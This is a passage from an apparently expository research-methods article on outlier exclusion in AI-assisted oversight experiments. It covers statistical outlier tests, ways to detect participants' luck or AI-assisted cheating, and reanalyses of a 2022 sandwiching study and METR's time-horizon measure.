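Researchers who chose a rule after seeing these scores could get whichever result they preferred, and could cite a respectable source for it.

The three positive results are also weaker than they look. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) showed by simulation that the median absolute deviation is too low on average in small samples. Extrapolating from two formulas fitted there for samples of more than 100 gives a shortfall of 16 to 19% in a panel of five. This estimate is rough, but correcting for it would lower the top scorer's 2.92 to about 2.4, below even the lenient cut-off. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations, keeping false flags at 5% also required a higher cut-off in smaller samples, 4.19 with ten observations compared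 with 3.60 with 40. The boxplot rule flagged at least one observation in about 20% of normal samples of ten.

### Accuracy scores are not normal

All these cut-offs assume that scores are normally distributed, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and on four-option questions it rarely falls much below the 25% expected from guessing. On an easy test, most people score near the top, so a high outlier is impossible and someone with an ordinary number of mistakes may be flagged as a low one. On a very hard test, most people score near 25%, so anyone who knows a little can look like a high outlier.

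Researchers often deal with such limits by converting accuracy into log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. This stretches the scale near its ends, so a rise from 84 to 94% counts for more than a rise from 54 to 64%. In the invented panel, the conversion raises the top scorer's ordinary z-score from 1.677 to 1.713, still just below the two-sided Grubbs cut-off. With the same answers, the modified z-score rises from 2.92 to 3.71, above all three of its cut-offs.

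A labelling company's workforce may also consist of many people with ordinary knowledge and a few experts. A rule that assumes a single bell curve would tend to flag the experts, although they are a normal part of the workforce. Five scores are too few to check the shape of the distribution. Grubbs warned experimenters not to take the probabilities too literally when data are not normal. In *Detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data*, Jones used simulations to compare eight rules for cases in which the distribution is unknown. A rule based on typical distances between observations was the most accurate, ahead of the popular rules based on standard deviations from the mean.

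### When two people stand out

A second strong participant can make both impossible to detect, which statisticians call masking. If the person with 64% in the invented panel had also scored 84%, the standard deviation would rise to 16.0 and both top scorers would have a z-score of only 1.09. Chamness and Traylor extended the limit on z-scores to k equal outliers:

largest possible z = √((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk))

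With two outliers among five people, this comes to 1.10, far below any of the Grubbs cut-offs. By the same formula, a rule of two standard deviations can flag two equally high scorers only if the panel has at least 11 people, and a rule of three needs at least 21. Masking may be common. If one worker in five were as good as the two whom Bowman and colleagues excluded, about a quarter of panels of five would include at least two such people.

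Removing the top scorer and testing again does not help, because the first test flags no one for removal. The generalized extreme studentized deviate test, which is designed for several outliers, always removes a set number of scores before determining how many of the removals were justified. But according to NIST, its cut-offs are reasonably accurate only for samples of about 15 or more.

A second extreme score affects the median absolute deviation less. With two scores of 84%, the median is still 58 and the median distance still 6, so both people get the same modified z-score as before, 2.92. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give a starker example with ten numbers, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and two at 8.2 and 8.3. The two large numbers have ordinary z-scores below 2 but modified z-scores of about 26.

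This protection ends when most participants are strong. In a panel with scores of 52, 55, 82, 84 and 86%, the modified z-scores of the two weakest people are about −5.1 and −4.6. Applying this rule in a sandwiching experiment would exclude the only two people who might be suitable for the experiment.

### Using more data

Most of these difficulties arise because the same five people provide both the suspicious score and the standard for judging it. If researchers already know the mean and standard deviation from other people's scores, the limit on z-scores disappears. GraphPad notes that this is routine in industrial quality control, where manufacturers know what is normal from past production. Grubbs recommended a separate test for when earlier data provide an independent standard deviation.

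Suppose that 30 workers from the same company had already answered the same questions without help and averaged 58%. A new participant who scored 84% would be more than three standard deviations above that average if the standard deviation was 8 points, but only 1.7 above it, and not especially unusual, if it was 15. These workers need no assisted session, so they cost less than full participants, and their scores can be reused for later panels. But even if none of the 30 reached 84%, up to about 10% of the workforce could still be that good.

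A statistical model of people and questions makes better use of the answers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each person has an ability a and each question a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e^(b − a))

Researchers estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. The abilities have no upper limit, each has its own standard error, and people who answered different questions can be compared if enough questions overlap. Researchers can therefore use the model to replace the rough calculation of luck for the 2022 study with one that accounts for each question's difficulty.

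*Hypothesis Testing for Detecting Outlier Evaluators* (2022) tests a related method on simulated groups in which normal evaluators had a true level of 66.95, five outliers had 75.10 and another five had 70.10. The method rarely flagged a normal evaluator. When the random noise had a standard deviation of 10, the method usually found the five large outliers, but it found the five smaller ones only when the standard deviation was below 6. These groups had more than ten members. In a panel of five, a model can measure each person's ability well but has only five abilities from which to judge what is usual.

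### What a flag means

A flag from Grubbs' test means that a score this extreme would be unlikely if everyone in the panel came from the same normal population. At the 5% level, a laboratory that tests ten panels with no real outliers has a 40% chance of flagging at least one person. The absence of a flag means even less in a panel of five, because the test can easily miss people as exceptional as the MMLU participant.

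For sandwiching, an outlier flag is also poor evidence that someone is unsuitable. If all five participants scored 84%, the test would flag no one, even though none of them would be a non-expert. If four scored 57% and one scored 58%, Grubbs' test would flag the 58%, although all five people might be ideal. A score limit fixed in advance avoids both errors, and 100 questions are enough to apply it with some confidence. With a limit of 70%, someone whose true accuracy was exactly 70% would score 84% or more only about once in a thousand tests. Scores closer to the limit are less certain, and excluding people on a noisy score introduces its own bias.

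Outlier rules are more useful for deciding which scores to investigate than for deciding which to exclude. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend keeping outliers in the analysis when their cause is unclear, even if they appear to be errors. ASTM's *E178 16*, an industrial standard on outlying observations, advises experimenters who find nothing abnormal to report the discordant values and to what extent they used them. A test can show that a value is unlikely to be due to chance without identifying its cause. In one of Grubbs' examples, two of eight projectiles fell well short of the others, and his test showed that chance was a very unlikely reason. They had yawed too much in flight, which nobody could have learned from the eight distances.

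## Telling expertise from luck and cheating

A participant can get an exceptional score because of knowledge or skill, luck, earlier exposure to the questions, forbidden use of web search or an AI model, or an interface fault that reveals answers. These causes can all produce the same total score, but they differ in how they affect more detailed data, such as how long each answer took and which questions the participant got wrong.

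### Causes and their signs

| Cause | Response times | Questions answered correctly | Written explanations | Wrong answers shared with an AI model | Score on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or skill | Short on easy questions, longer on hard ones | Most of the easy ones, and hard ones in the person's own subjects | Specific, and the person can add to them | No more than other people share | Still high |
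| Luck | Like everyone else's | Extra right answers scattered at random | Weak even for right answers | No more than other people share | Back to the panel's level |
| Earlier exposure | Very short on familiar questions | Those from one source, easy or hard | The answer without the reasons | Few | Lower, unless from the same source |
| Web search | Pauses before answering | Those with an answer that is easy to look up | Close to the wording of a web page | Few, unless the search engine shows AI answers | High unless someone is watching |
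| AI use | Similar for easy and hard questions | Those the model gets right | Fluent and general | Many | High unless someone is watching |
| Interface fault | Very short | Every question the fault affects | Missing or invented afterwards | Few | Lower once the fault is gone |

These causes can combine. For example, someone who is good at trivia may also look up the few answers they don't know. Annotators can also have seen questions before without cheating. Someone who prepared for one of the exams behind MMLU may remember some of the MMLU questions.

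Confidence ratings help identify luck. In the 2022 study, Bowman and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in every answer. Working alone, the four remaining MMLU participants reported an average confidence of 54%, close to their accuracy of 57%. If someone of similar ability had scored 84% through lucky guesses, their confidence would still have been about 54%.

The two outliers in 2022 probably did not copy from an AI model, because both did far better than the study's own model and would have needed a much stronger one. Web search could explain the MMLU score. On QuALITY, a few keyword searches in the text would probably not have been enough. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with a strong incentive to be right, but only 45 seconds with the text, could not answer such questions reliably. To cheat, a participant would have needed a way to read the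 story outside the five-minute limit. This reasoning does not apply to new experiments, because today's models are far better at both tasks.

### How often paid participants use AI

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, about paying people online to write free text. Of the 100 who had run such studies, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The paper's abstract gives this as 44% of respondents, but the other 55 respondents had not run such studies. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed AI-written answers.

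These figures are for researchers. For participants, Velutharambath and colleagues cite one estimate that 30 to 40% of online workers use language models to produce text, and another study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used one for open-ended questions. The rates for multiple-choice questions may be quite different. Choosing an option takes less effort than writing a paragraph, but a hard exam question gives people another reason to ask for help. Among the 155 researchers, too, nine said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey, which did not forbid it.

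Researchers mostly rely on weak signs to detect workers' AI use. Of the 44 who had noticed it, 28 mentioned a writing style that resembled AI output and 28 mentioned unusually fast completion. Only five had used automated detectors, and nine had heard about the AI use from the workers. Twenty-five excluded the answers and 17 rejected the workers' submissions. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones in this setting, so some honest workers have probably lost their pay.

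Detectors based on writing style don't work on single-letter answers. Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026), in *Just Be Human*, instead asked eleven questions taken from research on biases in human judgment, such as how many different committees of two can be formed from ten people. The researchers trained a standard classifier on the answers of 914 Prolific participants, 12 AI models and a system built to impersonate survey respondents. They tested it on models that were not in its training data. The classifier averaged 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. At a setting that caught 95% of the AI respondents, it wrongly flagged 1.3% of the people.

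The chance that a flagged respondent is an AI still depends on how common AI respondents are. About 89% of flagged respondents are AI if AI respondents make up 10% of the pool, but only 42% are if they make up 1%. A more serious limitation for oversight experiments is that every AI respondent in this test answered all the questions itself. The test would miss a participant who answers the bias questions personally and then asks a chatbot about the exam questions.

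### Keeping AI out of a comparison group

Two recent studies of whether AI helps novices with biology tasks each needed a group that worked without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on technical barriers. The 76 people in their no-AI group worked on site with study-provided laptops and phones. The researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, on the devices and the network. They also blocked e-mail and messaging, let participants read online forums but not post on them, and forbade them to study the topics between sessions.

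In an exit survey, four of the 76 still reported using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions. Leaving them out changed none of the study's conclusions. The true number could be higher, since people may not admit to breaking a rule.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, relied more on trust. They told the no-AI group to use a search view without AI summaries, gave the tests code names to make cheating harder, and logged every AI request on their own platform. They could not rule out AI use elsewhere, but they argued that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they were in-person staff paid hourly without performance bonuses.

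A few participants nevertheless found questions from two public tests online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one test, and for the other they asked participants not to look at the answers. The argument about pay would also apply to the 2022 participants, whose wages did not depend on their answers. Such pay makes cheating less likely, but workers may still cheat to impress an employer who could hire them again.

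### Checking the interface and the logs

Researchers should first look for faults in the interface, because they can do this without involving the participant. They can search the page's source code for the answer key, try to reopen a question after seeing its answer, and check whether reloading the page restarts the timer. If several questions share a text, researchers should also check whether participants could have read it for longer than the time limit.

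In the 2022 study, everyone in a group had the same questions and the interface revealed the answers, so a participant who finished early could have passed them on. There is no evidence that anyone did. Bowman and colleagues expected to have participants practice only on a different task in later work, which would also remove this opportunity.

The next step is to examine the logs. For *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a platform that kept unusually detailed ones. They taught students either game theory or Python, gave some of them a chatbot to learn with, and then gave everyone an exam without AI. The platform recorded each question a student opened, each submission and each chat message. It also checked the answer box every five seconds and saved a copy if the text had changed, which lets researchers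 see whether an answer grew gradually or appeared all at once.

Every pattern in a log can have an innocent explanation. An answer that appears all at once may come from a chatbot or from the participant's own draft in a notepad. A long pause before a right answer may be a web search, but it may also be careful thought or a phone call. A participant who leaves the browser window may only be reading a message. Very fast right answers suggest a leaked answer key, but someone who knows the subject well would also be expected to answer quickly. Comparing the suspected participant with the others helps a little, because if everyone pauses as often, the pauses are not evidence against that participant.

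Screen recordings are better evidence than logs, but they can also miss cheating because they don't show a second device, such as a phone. Yi and colleagues required students to record their screens, and staff checked the recordings for use of outside resources. The researchers later removed 11 students who had passed this check, because their code suggested that they had cheated.

### Comparing answers question by question

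Researchers can then sort the questions by subject and by how many of the other participants got them right. If the MMLU outlier was good at trivia, they should have had a large lead on factual questions and little or none on calculations. Web search would produce much the same pattern, since facts are easier to look up than the result of a calculation. A large lead on calculations would count against both explanations.

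Question difficulty is more useful for detecting a leaked answer key. An expert usually makes more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones, whereas someone with the key gets both right equally often. But the researchers can estimate difficulty only very roughly from four other participants, and a specialist will find some questions easy that everyone else got wrong.

Shared wrong answers are often better evidence of copying than shared right ones. Two people who know a subject will independently give the same right answers, but they have less reason to make the same mistakes. Suppose a participant and a popular AI model both get the same 12 four-option questions wrong and choose the same wrong option on 11 of them. If each wrong option were equally tempting, they would match on at least 11 by chance about once in 21,000 cases.

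In practice, some wrong options are much more tempting than others. If the participant had a 70% chance of choosing the model's wrong option on each question, 11 or more matches would occur about 8.5% of the time. Researchers should therefore compare the participant's matches with those of other panel members on the same questions. They also need to know which model to compare against, and the best current models may make too few mistakes on exam questions for any comparison.

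Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a related method that needs no answer key. Researchers first collect an AI model's answers to the questions and group the questions by those answers. Within each group, such as the questions the model answered with B, they measure how often a participant agrees with another participant about the same question. They then subtract how often the first participant's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question in the group.

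A participant who copied B every time would match the colleague equally often in both comparisons, so their average score would be near zero. One who thought about the questions would tend to agree with the colleague more often when both answered the same question. The score therefore measures what a participant contributes beyond the AI's answers.

The method is suited to detecting people who copy the AI on some questions and answer honestly or at random on others. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that detecting more elaborate cheating, such as working out an answer and then deciding whether to replace it, may require checking many answers against the truth. The method also assumes that human judgment is better than the AI's, which may be true when people label texts by personal preference. On exam questions that the AI nearly always gets right, an expert gives almost the same answers as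 a copier, and both would score close to zero.

### Reading written explanations

Explanations can show that a participant knew less or more than they should have at that point in the study. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked people to bet on whether a robot would put a bottle in a bin, and to explain each bet in a few words. Of the 337 people who finished, the researchers removed 11 for suspected AI use. Some explanations contained stock chatbot phrases, such as an offer of a sample explanation, or were written in the second person, as if to advise someone else on the bet. Others mentioned videos the participant had not yet seen, or were written as though the participant wasn't sure the demonstrations had taken place.

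Such contradictions are better evidence than a fluent style, because careful writers may also write fluently. But a participant who mentions earlier videos too soon may only have misunderstood the question.

Yi and colleagues removed 11 of the 92 students who would otherwise have remained in the Python course. These students had systematically used syntax that neither the course nor their recorded chats had introduced and that did not fit the programming experience they had reported. Requiring all three conditions avoids removing students who learned the syntax from the chatbot or from another language.

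The rule still cannot show where the knowledge came from. The study admitted only people who had never learned Python, so a student who hid some knowledge of it would have looked the same as one who copied from an AI. Both should be excluded from the analysis. The students also had a reason to cheat, because the top 30% received a bonus of 100 or 200 yuan on top of a basic payment of 150. The researchers applied no such check to game theory, where students only filled in blanks. Multiple-choice answers don't show a student's reasoning either, so researchers who use them will learn more if they also ask for a sentence of explanation on some questions.

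### Interviewing the participant

An interview is more useful for collecting facts than for judging honesty. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) reports that researchers agree no one has demonstrated a simple verbal cue that people can use to detect lies. An evasive-sounding answer is therefore very weak evidence of dishonesty, because the participant may be nervous, speaking a second language, or unable to remember a question from three weeks ago.

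It is better to ask how the participant worked and then follow up on the details. *Cues to Deception and Ability to Detect Lies* (2007) describes police interviews in which officers base their questions on what the person has already said instead of a fixed list. If a participant mentions years of pub quizzes, the researchers can ask which subjects they usually answer for their team and check whether the scores match. They can also ask the participant to talk through a few hard questions from the test and then a related one that was not on it. Someone who understands the subject should be able to do this, though people who recognise right answers easily are not always good at explaining them.

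To avoid seeming to accuse anyone, the researchers can invite several participants, including some with average scores, and tell them that nothing they say will affect their pay. This also makes an admission more likely, and an admission is much better evidence than any of the signs above.

### Retesting on new questions

If doubt remains, the researchers can give the participant new questions while someone watches. The questions should match the originals in subject, difficulty and time limit, and should not be available online. The participant should work on the researchers' own computer, or at least on a video call that shows the desk as well as the face. About 30 questions should usually be enough, as in the screening test for MMLU. Retesting a few ordinary participants as well helps show whether the new questions are harder or being watched makes everyone do worse.

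Similarly, an examination board that doubts a score may offer the candidate a supervised retest before cancelling the score. The candidate then doesn't have to prove how they got the first score, which even an honest person may be unable to do.

A retest also guards against mistaking luck for skill, which is more likely when researchers search a large group for exceptional people. In 2004, two psychologists reported finding 29 "wizards" of lie detection. To qualify as experts, people had to score at least 80% on at least two of three tests, on which average scores are close to 50%. A critique in 2007 argued that chance could explain the results.

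Suppose that 3,000 people each take three tests of ten video clips, and that everyone guesses. Each person has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight clips right on any one test and a 0.9% chance of doing so on at least two of the three. About 26 people would then qualify as wizards by luck.

One of the two psychologists defended the finding in a reply. Researchers have also examined thousands of college students without finding a single expert by the same standard, which counts against a pure chance explanation. If guessing could produce wizards, it should have produced some among the students too, provided enough of them took all three tests.

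A later experiment separated skill from luck more directly by testing people twice. Two experts, both correctional officers, scored over 80% on the first test and 90% on the second. Lucky guessers would have fallen back to about 50% on the second test. Superforecasters have similarly kept their lead over years of new questions.

The material in a retest matters because a skill can be limited to one kind of material. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students judged video clips in two sessions a week apart. Their scores were highly consistent between sessions when the clips showed children answering yes-or-no questions about something they had done wrong, but not significantly correlated when the clips showed adults telling true or invented stories. Likewise, a trivia expert who is retested on mathematics may fail even if they didn't cheat on the first test.

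### How much a retest changes the odds

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a retest can achieve. Suppose that 10% of participants break the rules and that half of these score above 80%. Of the other 90%, only 2% score that high, all through real expertise. These figures are illustrative. For a participant who scores above 80%,

probability of cheating = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74

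Among 1,000 participants, 50 cheats and 18 honest experts would score above 80%. Most high scorers would therefore be cheats, even though most participants are honest, because so few honest participants score that high.

Now suppose that all 68 take an observed retest, and that 90% of the experts but only 2% of the cheats again score above 80%. About 16 experts and one cheat would pass, while about two experts and 49 cheats would fail. The probability of having cheated is therefore about 6% for a person who passes and 96% for a person who fails.

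The result depends on the assumed rates, and the evidence on these varies widely. Violette and colleagues removed about 3% of the people who finished their study. In the study cited by Velutharambath and colleagues, 34% of Prolific participants reported using AI for open-ended questions.

| Participants who break the rules | Experts among the rest | Probability of cheating after a high score | After passing the retest | After failing the retest |
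|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 74% | 6% | 96% |
| 3% | 2% | 44% | 2% | 88% |
| 34% | 2% | 93% | 22% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 36% | 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 92% | 20% | 99% |

Before the retest, the probability of cheating ranges from 36 to 93%, so an accusation based on the score alone would mostly reflect the researchers' assumptions. If the annotator passes, the probability is at most 22%. Failing is less conclusive when honest experts are common. In the fourth row, about one in six of those who fail are honest people who underperformed.

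The retest is informative because participants take it under observation. If they took it at home and half of the cheaters scored above 80% again, a pass would lower the probability that a participant had cheated only from 74% to 61%.

Researchers can include other warning signs in the same way. A sign that is twice as common among cheaters as among honest high scorers doubles the odds of cheating, which raises a probability of 74% to 85%. But researchers should not multiply the odds separately for every sign. A participant who drafts answers in another program will leave the browser window, pause for a long time and paste in complete text. These three signs have one innocent cause, so treating them as independent would make the case against an honest person look much stronger than it is.

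## What removing the best participant does to the results

Even when researchers know why a participant did so well, they still have to work out how excluding that person changes their findings. For the 2022 study, the published averages are enough to calculate most of the effect, but they leave out one important number, which is how well the two excluded participants did with the model's help.

### The 2022 study with all ten participants

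Including the excluded participants raises average unassisted accuracy to 62.6% on MMLU, or (4 × 57.2 + 84)/5, and to 56.7% on QuALITY. The gap between the model's best results and unassisted people, which Bowman and colleagues called "a large margin" on both tasks, shrinks from 8.4 points to 3.0 on MMLU and from 18.3 to 10.2 on QuALITY.

The smaller margins are also too uncertain for us to infer much about the labelling company's other workers. If one person in a panel of five scores d points above the average of the other four, the standard error of the panel's average is at least d/5, which is 5.4 points on MMLU and 8.1 on QuALITY. A 95% confidence interval for five people extends 2.78 standard errors each way, or at least 15 points on MMLU and 22 on QuALITY. The average worker might therefore be well below the model on either task, or above it.

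The uplift depends on the missing number. If x is the excluded participant's assisted accuracy in per cent, the uplift for all five people is

MMLU: (4 × 18.2 + x − 84)/5 = (x − 11.2)/5

QuALITY: (4 × 28.2 + x − 89)/5 = (x + 23.8)/5

A difference of five points in x changes the uplift by one point.

| If the excluded participant, with help, ... | Uplift on MMLU | Uplift on QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
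| gets every question right | 17.8 | 24.8 |
| scores the same as without help | 14.6 | 22.6 |
| scores the same as the other four with help | 12.8 | 20.1 |
| adopts the answers from the model's best method | 10.9 | 18.1 |
| adopts the answers the model gives when asked directly | 9.2 | 16.6 |
| *Published uplift, four participants* | *18.2* | *28.2* |

The instructions for QuALITY make it plausible that such a strong participant would do worse with help. They told participants not to read the story from start to finish and said they would have to ask the assistant for help. A speed-reader who followed them would not have used the skill behind the 89%.

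Two of the study's conclusions hold for any plausible value of x. The first is that the panel as a whole did better with the model than without it. On MMLU, the uplift would reach zero only if the excluded participant had scored 11% with the model's help, less than half the score expected from guessing. On QuALITY, the uplift would stay positive even if that participant had scored zero. The second conclusion is that the assisted panel beat the model's best result, which is true unless the excluded participant's assisted score was about 27% or lower, close to the score expected from guessing.

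The published uplifts are too high as estimates for everyone hired, by at least 0.4 points on MMLU and 3.4 on QuALITY, and possibly by 7 and 10. The excluded participants could have gained at most 16 points on MMLU and 11 on QuALITY, which is less than the others gained on average, so including them must lower the result.

It is also uncertain whether the uplift would extend to other workers. If the excluded participant scored below about 78% with help on MMLU, or below about 80% on QuALITY, a standard t test on the five participants' gains could not have distinguished the average gain from zero, however similar the other four gains were.

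The gain of up to 36 points is the most fragile figure because it comes from a vote in which one confident person can outweigh four unsure ones. Bowman and colleagues treated each participant's confidence as a probability for the chosen option and divided the rest equally among the other three options. They then multiplied the participants' probabilities for each option and picked the option with the highest product. If four people choose B with 42% confidence and a fifth chooses A with certainty, which the researchers counted as 99%, A's product is about 13 times B's.

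The four QuALITY participants were only 38% confident on average when they worked alone. If the excluded participant was usually certain, the five-person vote would mostly have followed that person. If it had followed them on every question, it would have scored 89% without help, leaving at most 11 points for the model to add. The paper does not report the excluded participants' confidence, so the real figure could be anywhere between these extremes.

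x cannot be determined from the paper either, and the paper announces no release of individual answers. It reports that all participants exceeded 71% with the model's help. If "all" includes the two excluded people, they did not simply adopt the model's answers, and the uplift for five people was at least about 12 points on MMLU and 19 on QuALITY. But the paper says earlier that its results cover only four people per task, so "all" probably refers only to them. Transcripts of the experiment have survived, since Recchia and colleagues reanalysed them, and anyone who has the excluded participants' assisted answers could calculate x in minutes.

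### Selection on a noisy baseline

Dropping the top scorer can create an apparent uplift even if the model helps nobody. Suppose five people all have a true accuracy of 57% and each answers 100 questions alone. Luck gives each score a standard error of √(0.57 × 0.43/100), or 4.95 percentage points. The researchers then drop the person with the highest score, who came top only through luck.

Luck on such a test roughly follows a normal distribution, and the largest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. (This is the integral of 5xφ(x)Φ(x)⁴ over all x, where φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x.) The standard deviation here is 4.95 points, so the top scorer will on average be about 1.163 × 4.95 = 5.8 points above 57%. Luck averages out across the five, so the other four will on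 average be a combined 5.8 points below 57%, or about 1.4 points each.

In the assisted condition, these four people answer new questions and are no longer unlucky on average. If the model is useless, they will score 57%, and the experiment will show an uplift of 1.4 points. In a panel of n people, the false uplift is

e × (standard error of one score)/(n − 1)

where e is the expected maximum of n normal draws.

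| Panel size | e | False uplift with 100 questions | False uplift with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.846 | 2.1 points | 4.7 points |
| 5 | 1.163 | 1.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 1.539 | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 30 | 2.043 | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |

In a real panel, people also differ in ability, so only part of the top scorer's lead is luck. Suppose true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points among the workers and each again answers 100 questions. Dropping the top scorer of five then lowers the remaining average by about 3.2 points, about 2.6 because the remaining workers are less able and 0.6 because they were unlucky. A sandwiching experiment needs less able people, so only the 0.6 points are an error, whereas all 3.2 points are an error in a study of how accurate typical workers are.

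The leads in the 2022 study were so large that they must have been mostly real, and luck probably added no more than about a point to either uplift. Luck matters more in studies with short tests or small effects, and it also affects rules with a fixed limit, such as the pre-test limits discussed earlier. Suppose a study removes everyone who scores above 70% on 100 questions. It would remove nearly half of the people whose true accuracy is exactly 70%, and those who stayed would average about 67%. Unless the study measured their baseline again with new questions, their later uplift would look about three points too large.

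### What a panel loses with its best member

A strong participant is the most likely to show that assistance can do harm. By the earlier estimate, the excluded MMLU participant knew about 79 answers in 100 and the others about 43 each, so this person had almost twice as many correct answers to lose by trusting a persuasive but mistaken assistant.

Bowman and colleagues print a conversation in which the assistant misled a participant. The question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment, and the right answer was authoritarian leadership. The participant asked about one style at a time, the assistant wrongly ruled out the authoritarian style, and the participant chose the democratic one. Someone good at trivia might have known the answer and ignored the assistant, or known it and still deferred to the assistant. If strong participants often deferred, the assistant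 would be making good supervisors worse, and this would be hard to detect in a panel without strong participants. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple explanations from an AI system made people trust it too much and lowered the team's performance.

The exclusion also hides how well people can do without AI. Working without the model, the two excluded participants scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, while the others' pooled votes with the model's help scored 78.0% and 86.0%. The questions differed between conditions, so the narrower gap on QuALITY may mean little. But the most accurate answers in the experiment apparently came from two people working without AI, provided that neither cheated. The averages of the other eight participants don't show this, and it would matter to an organisation choosing between better tools and better staff.

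Researchers also lose the chance to learn from strong participants' methods. The paper describes useful techniques that participants found. On MMLU, some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation each time. Others asked for facts and definitions before asking the question itself, so that a wrong answer from the assistant would not influence them. On QuALITY, some included facts they had already confirmed in their next question. A trivia expert could also test the assistant on a fact they already know before trusting it on a related one.

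The remaining participants needed better ways of catching errors. On 84 of the MMLU questions, their pooled vote with the model's help reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of these answers were right, which left about 16 wrong. A fifth participant who knew more might have disagreed on some of those 16, and the transcripts would then have shown how that person noticed the errors.

### Claims that a model exceeds people

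When researchers compare a model with people, removing the best person makes the model look better, because it lowers the human average and removes the clearest counterexample to the claim that the model exceeds people. In the 2022 study, the model's best result beat the average person on both tasks even with everyone included, but on each task at least one person in five beat the model. The claim is therefore accurate only for the average participant.

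Other selection rules make people look better than they are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months.

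Kwa and colleagues estimated how long a task takes people by timing several professionals and taking the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n times) of the successful attempts. People made 558 timed attempts at the longer tasks, and 286 succeeded.

The practical reason for the filter was the difficulty of collecting enough attempts to estimate how success depends on time. The principled reason was that many people failed because of things that do not apply to a model, such as boredom, interruption or missing expertise. The pay also encouraged some to guess quickly or give up, because they could earn more by moving on to another task.

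People who finish a task tend to be the faster ones. Suppose four people would need one, two, four and eight hours, and the two slowest give up. The geometric mean of the successful times is 1.4 hours, compared with 2.8 for all four people. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successful times makes tasks look shorter than they are and so understates what models can do. They expect the bias to be largest for long tasks, which often fewer than half of the people completed.

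Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people, using the same method as for models. It was about 1.5 hours, although the people were paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because people had incentives to give up. Comparing a model's horizon with the time people were allowed therefore holds the model to a standard that these people did not meet.

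Researchers could include failed attempts by using survival analysis, which handles data where some times are known only to exceed a certain value. An attempt that fails after three hours would then count as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. In a later note on the limitations of the measure, METR (2026) confirmed that this would increase the measured task lengths, and estimated that different conventions for human times could change the time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

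Tadepalli notes that people received a bonus for finishing a task faster than everyone else, which also biases measured times downward. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* objects that people could drop tasks they made no progress on and that the average included only successful attempts.

Other features of the method make tasks look longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the human times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the people in the study know less about the surrounding project than professionals who do such work every day. When Kwa and colleagues tested real problems from their own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The filter may therefore affect the final figure less than METR's choice of whom to hire.

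A constant bias would not affect the growth rate. If the filter halved every task length, all time horizons would halve too, and the doubling time would stay the same. If it mainly shortened long tasks, it would understate recent models' time horizons most and make progress look slower than it was. Few long tasks have measured human times, so those times can't show whether the bias is constant. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of its 228 tasks. Tadepalli counts only five tasks with measured times among the 31 rated at eight hours or more.

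### The dispute over tests of group differences

Many experiments give the AI system to one group of people and not to another, then test whether the groups differ. When removing outliers, researchers can compare each score with the scores in its own group or with everyone's. *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis* (André, 2021) reports that both methods were common in the psychology articles it surveyed, and argues that only comparing with everyone's scores is acceptable.

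If the AI has no effect, all participants come from the same population, and the split into groups is arbitrary. Looking for outliers within each group ignores this. A score of 80% might count as an outlier in a group that happens to average 50% but not in one that averages 60%, and removing it lowers the lower average further. Removing extreme scores also makes each group look more uniform than it is, so a chance difference looks more reliable. In André's simulations and reanalyses of real data, removal within groups led tests to report a difference that did not exist up to 43% of the time, compared with the 5% expected at the usual significance level.

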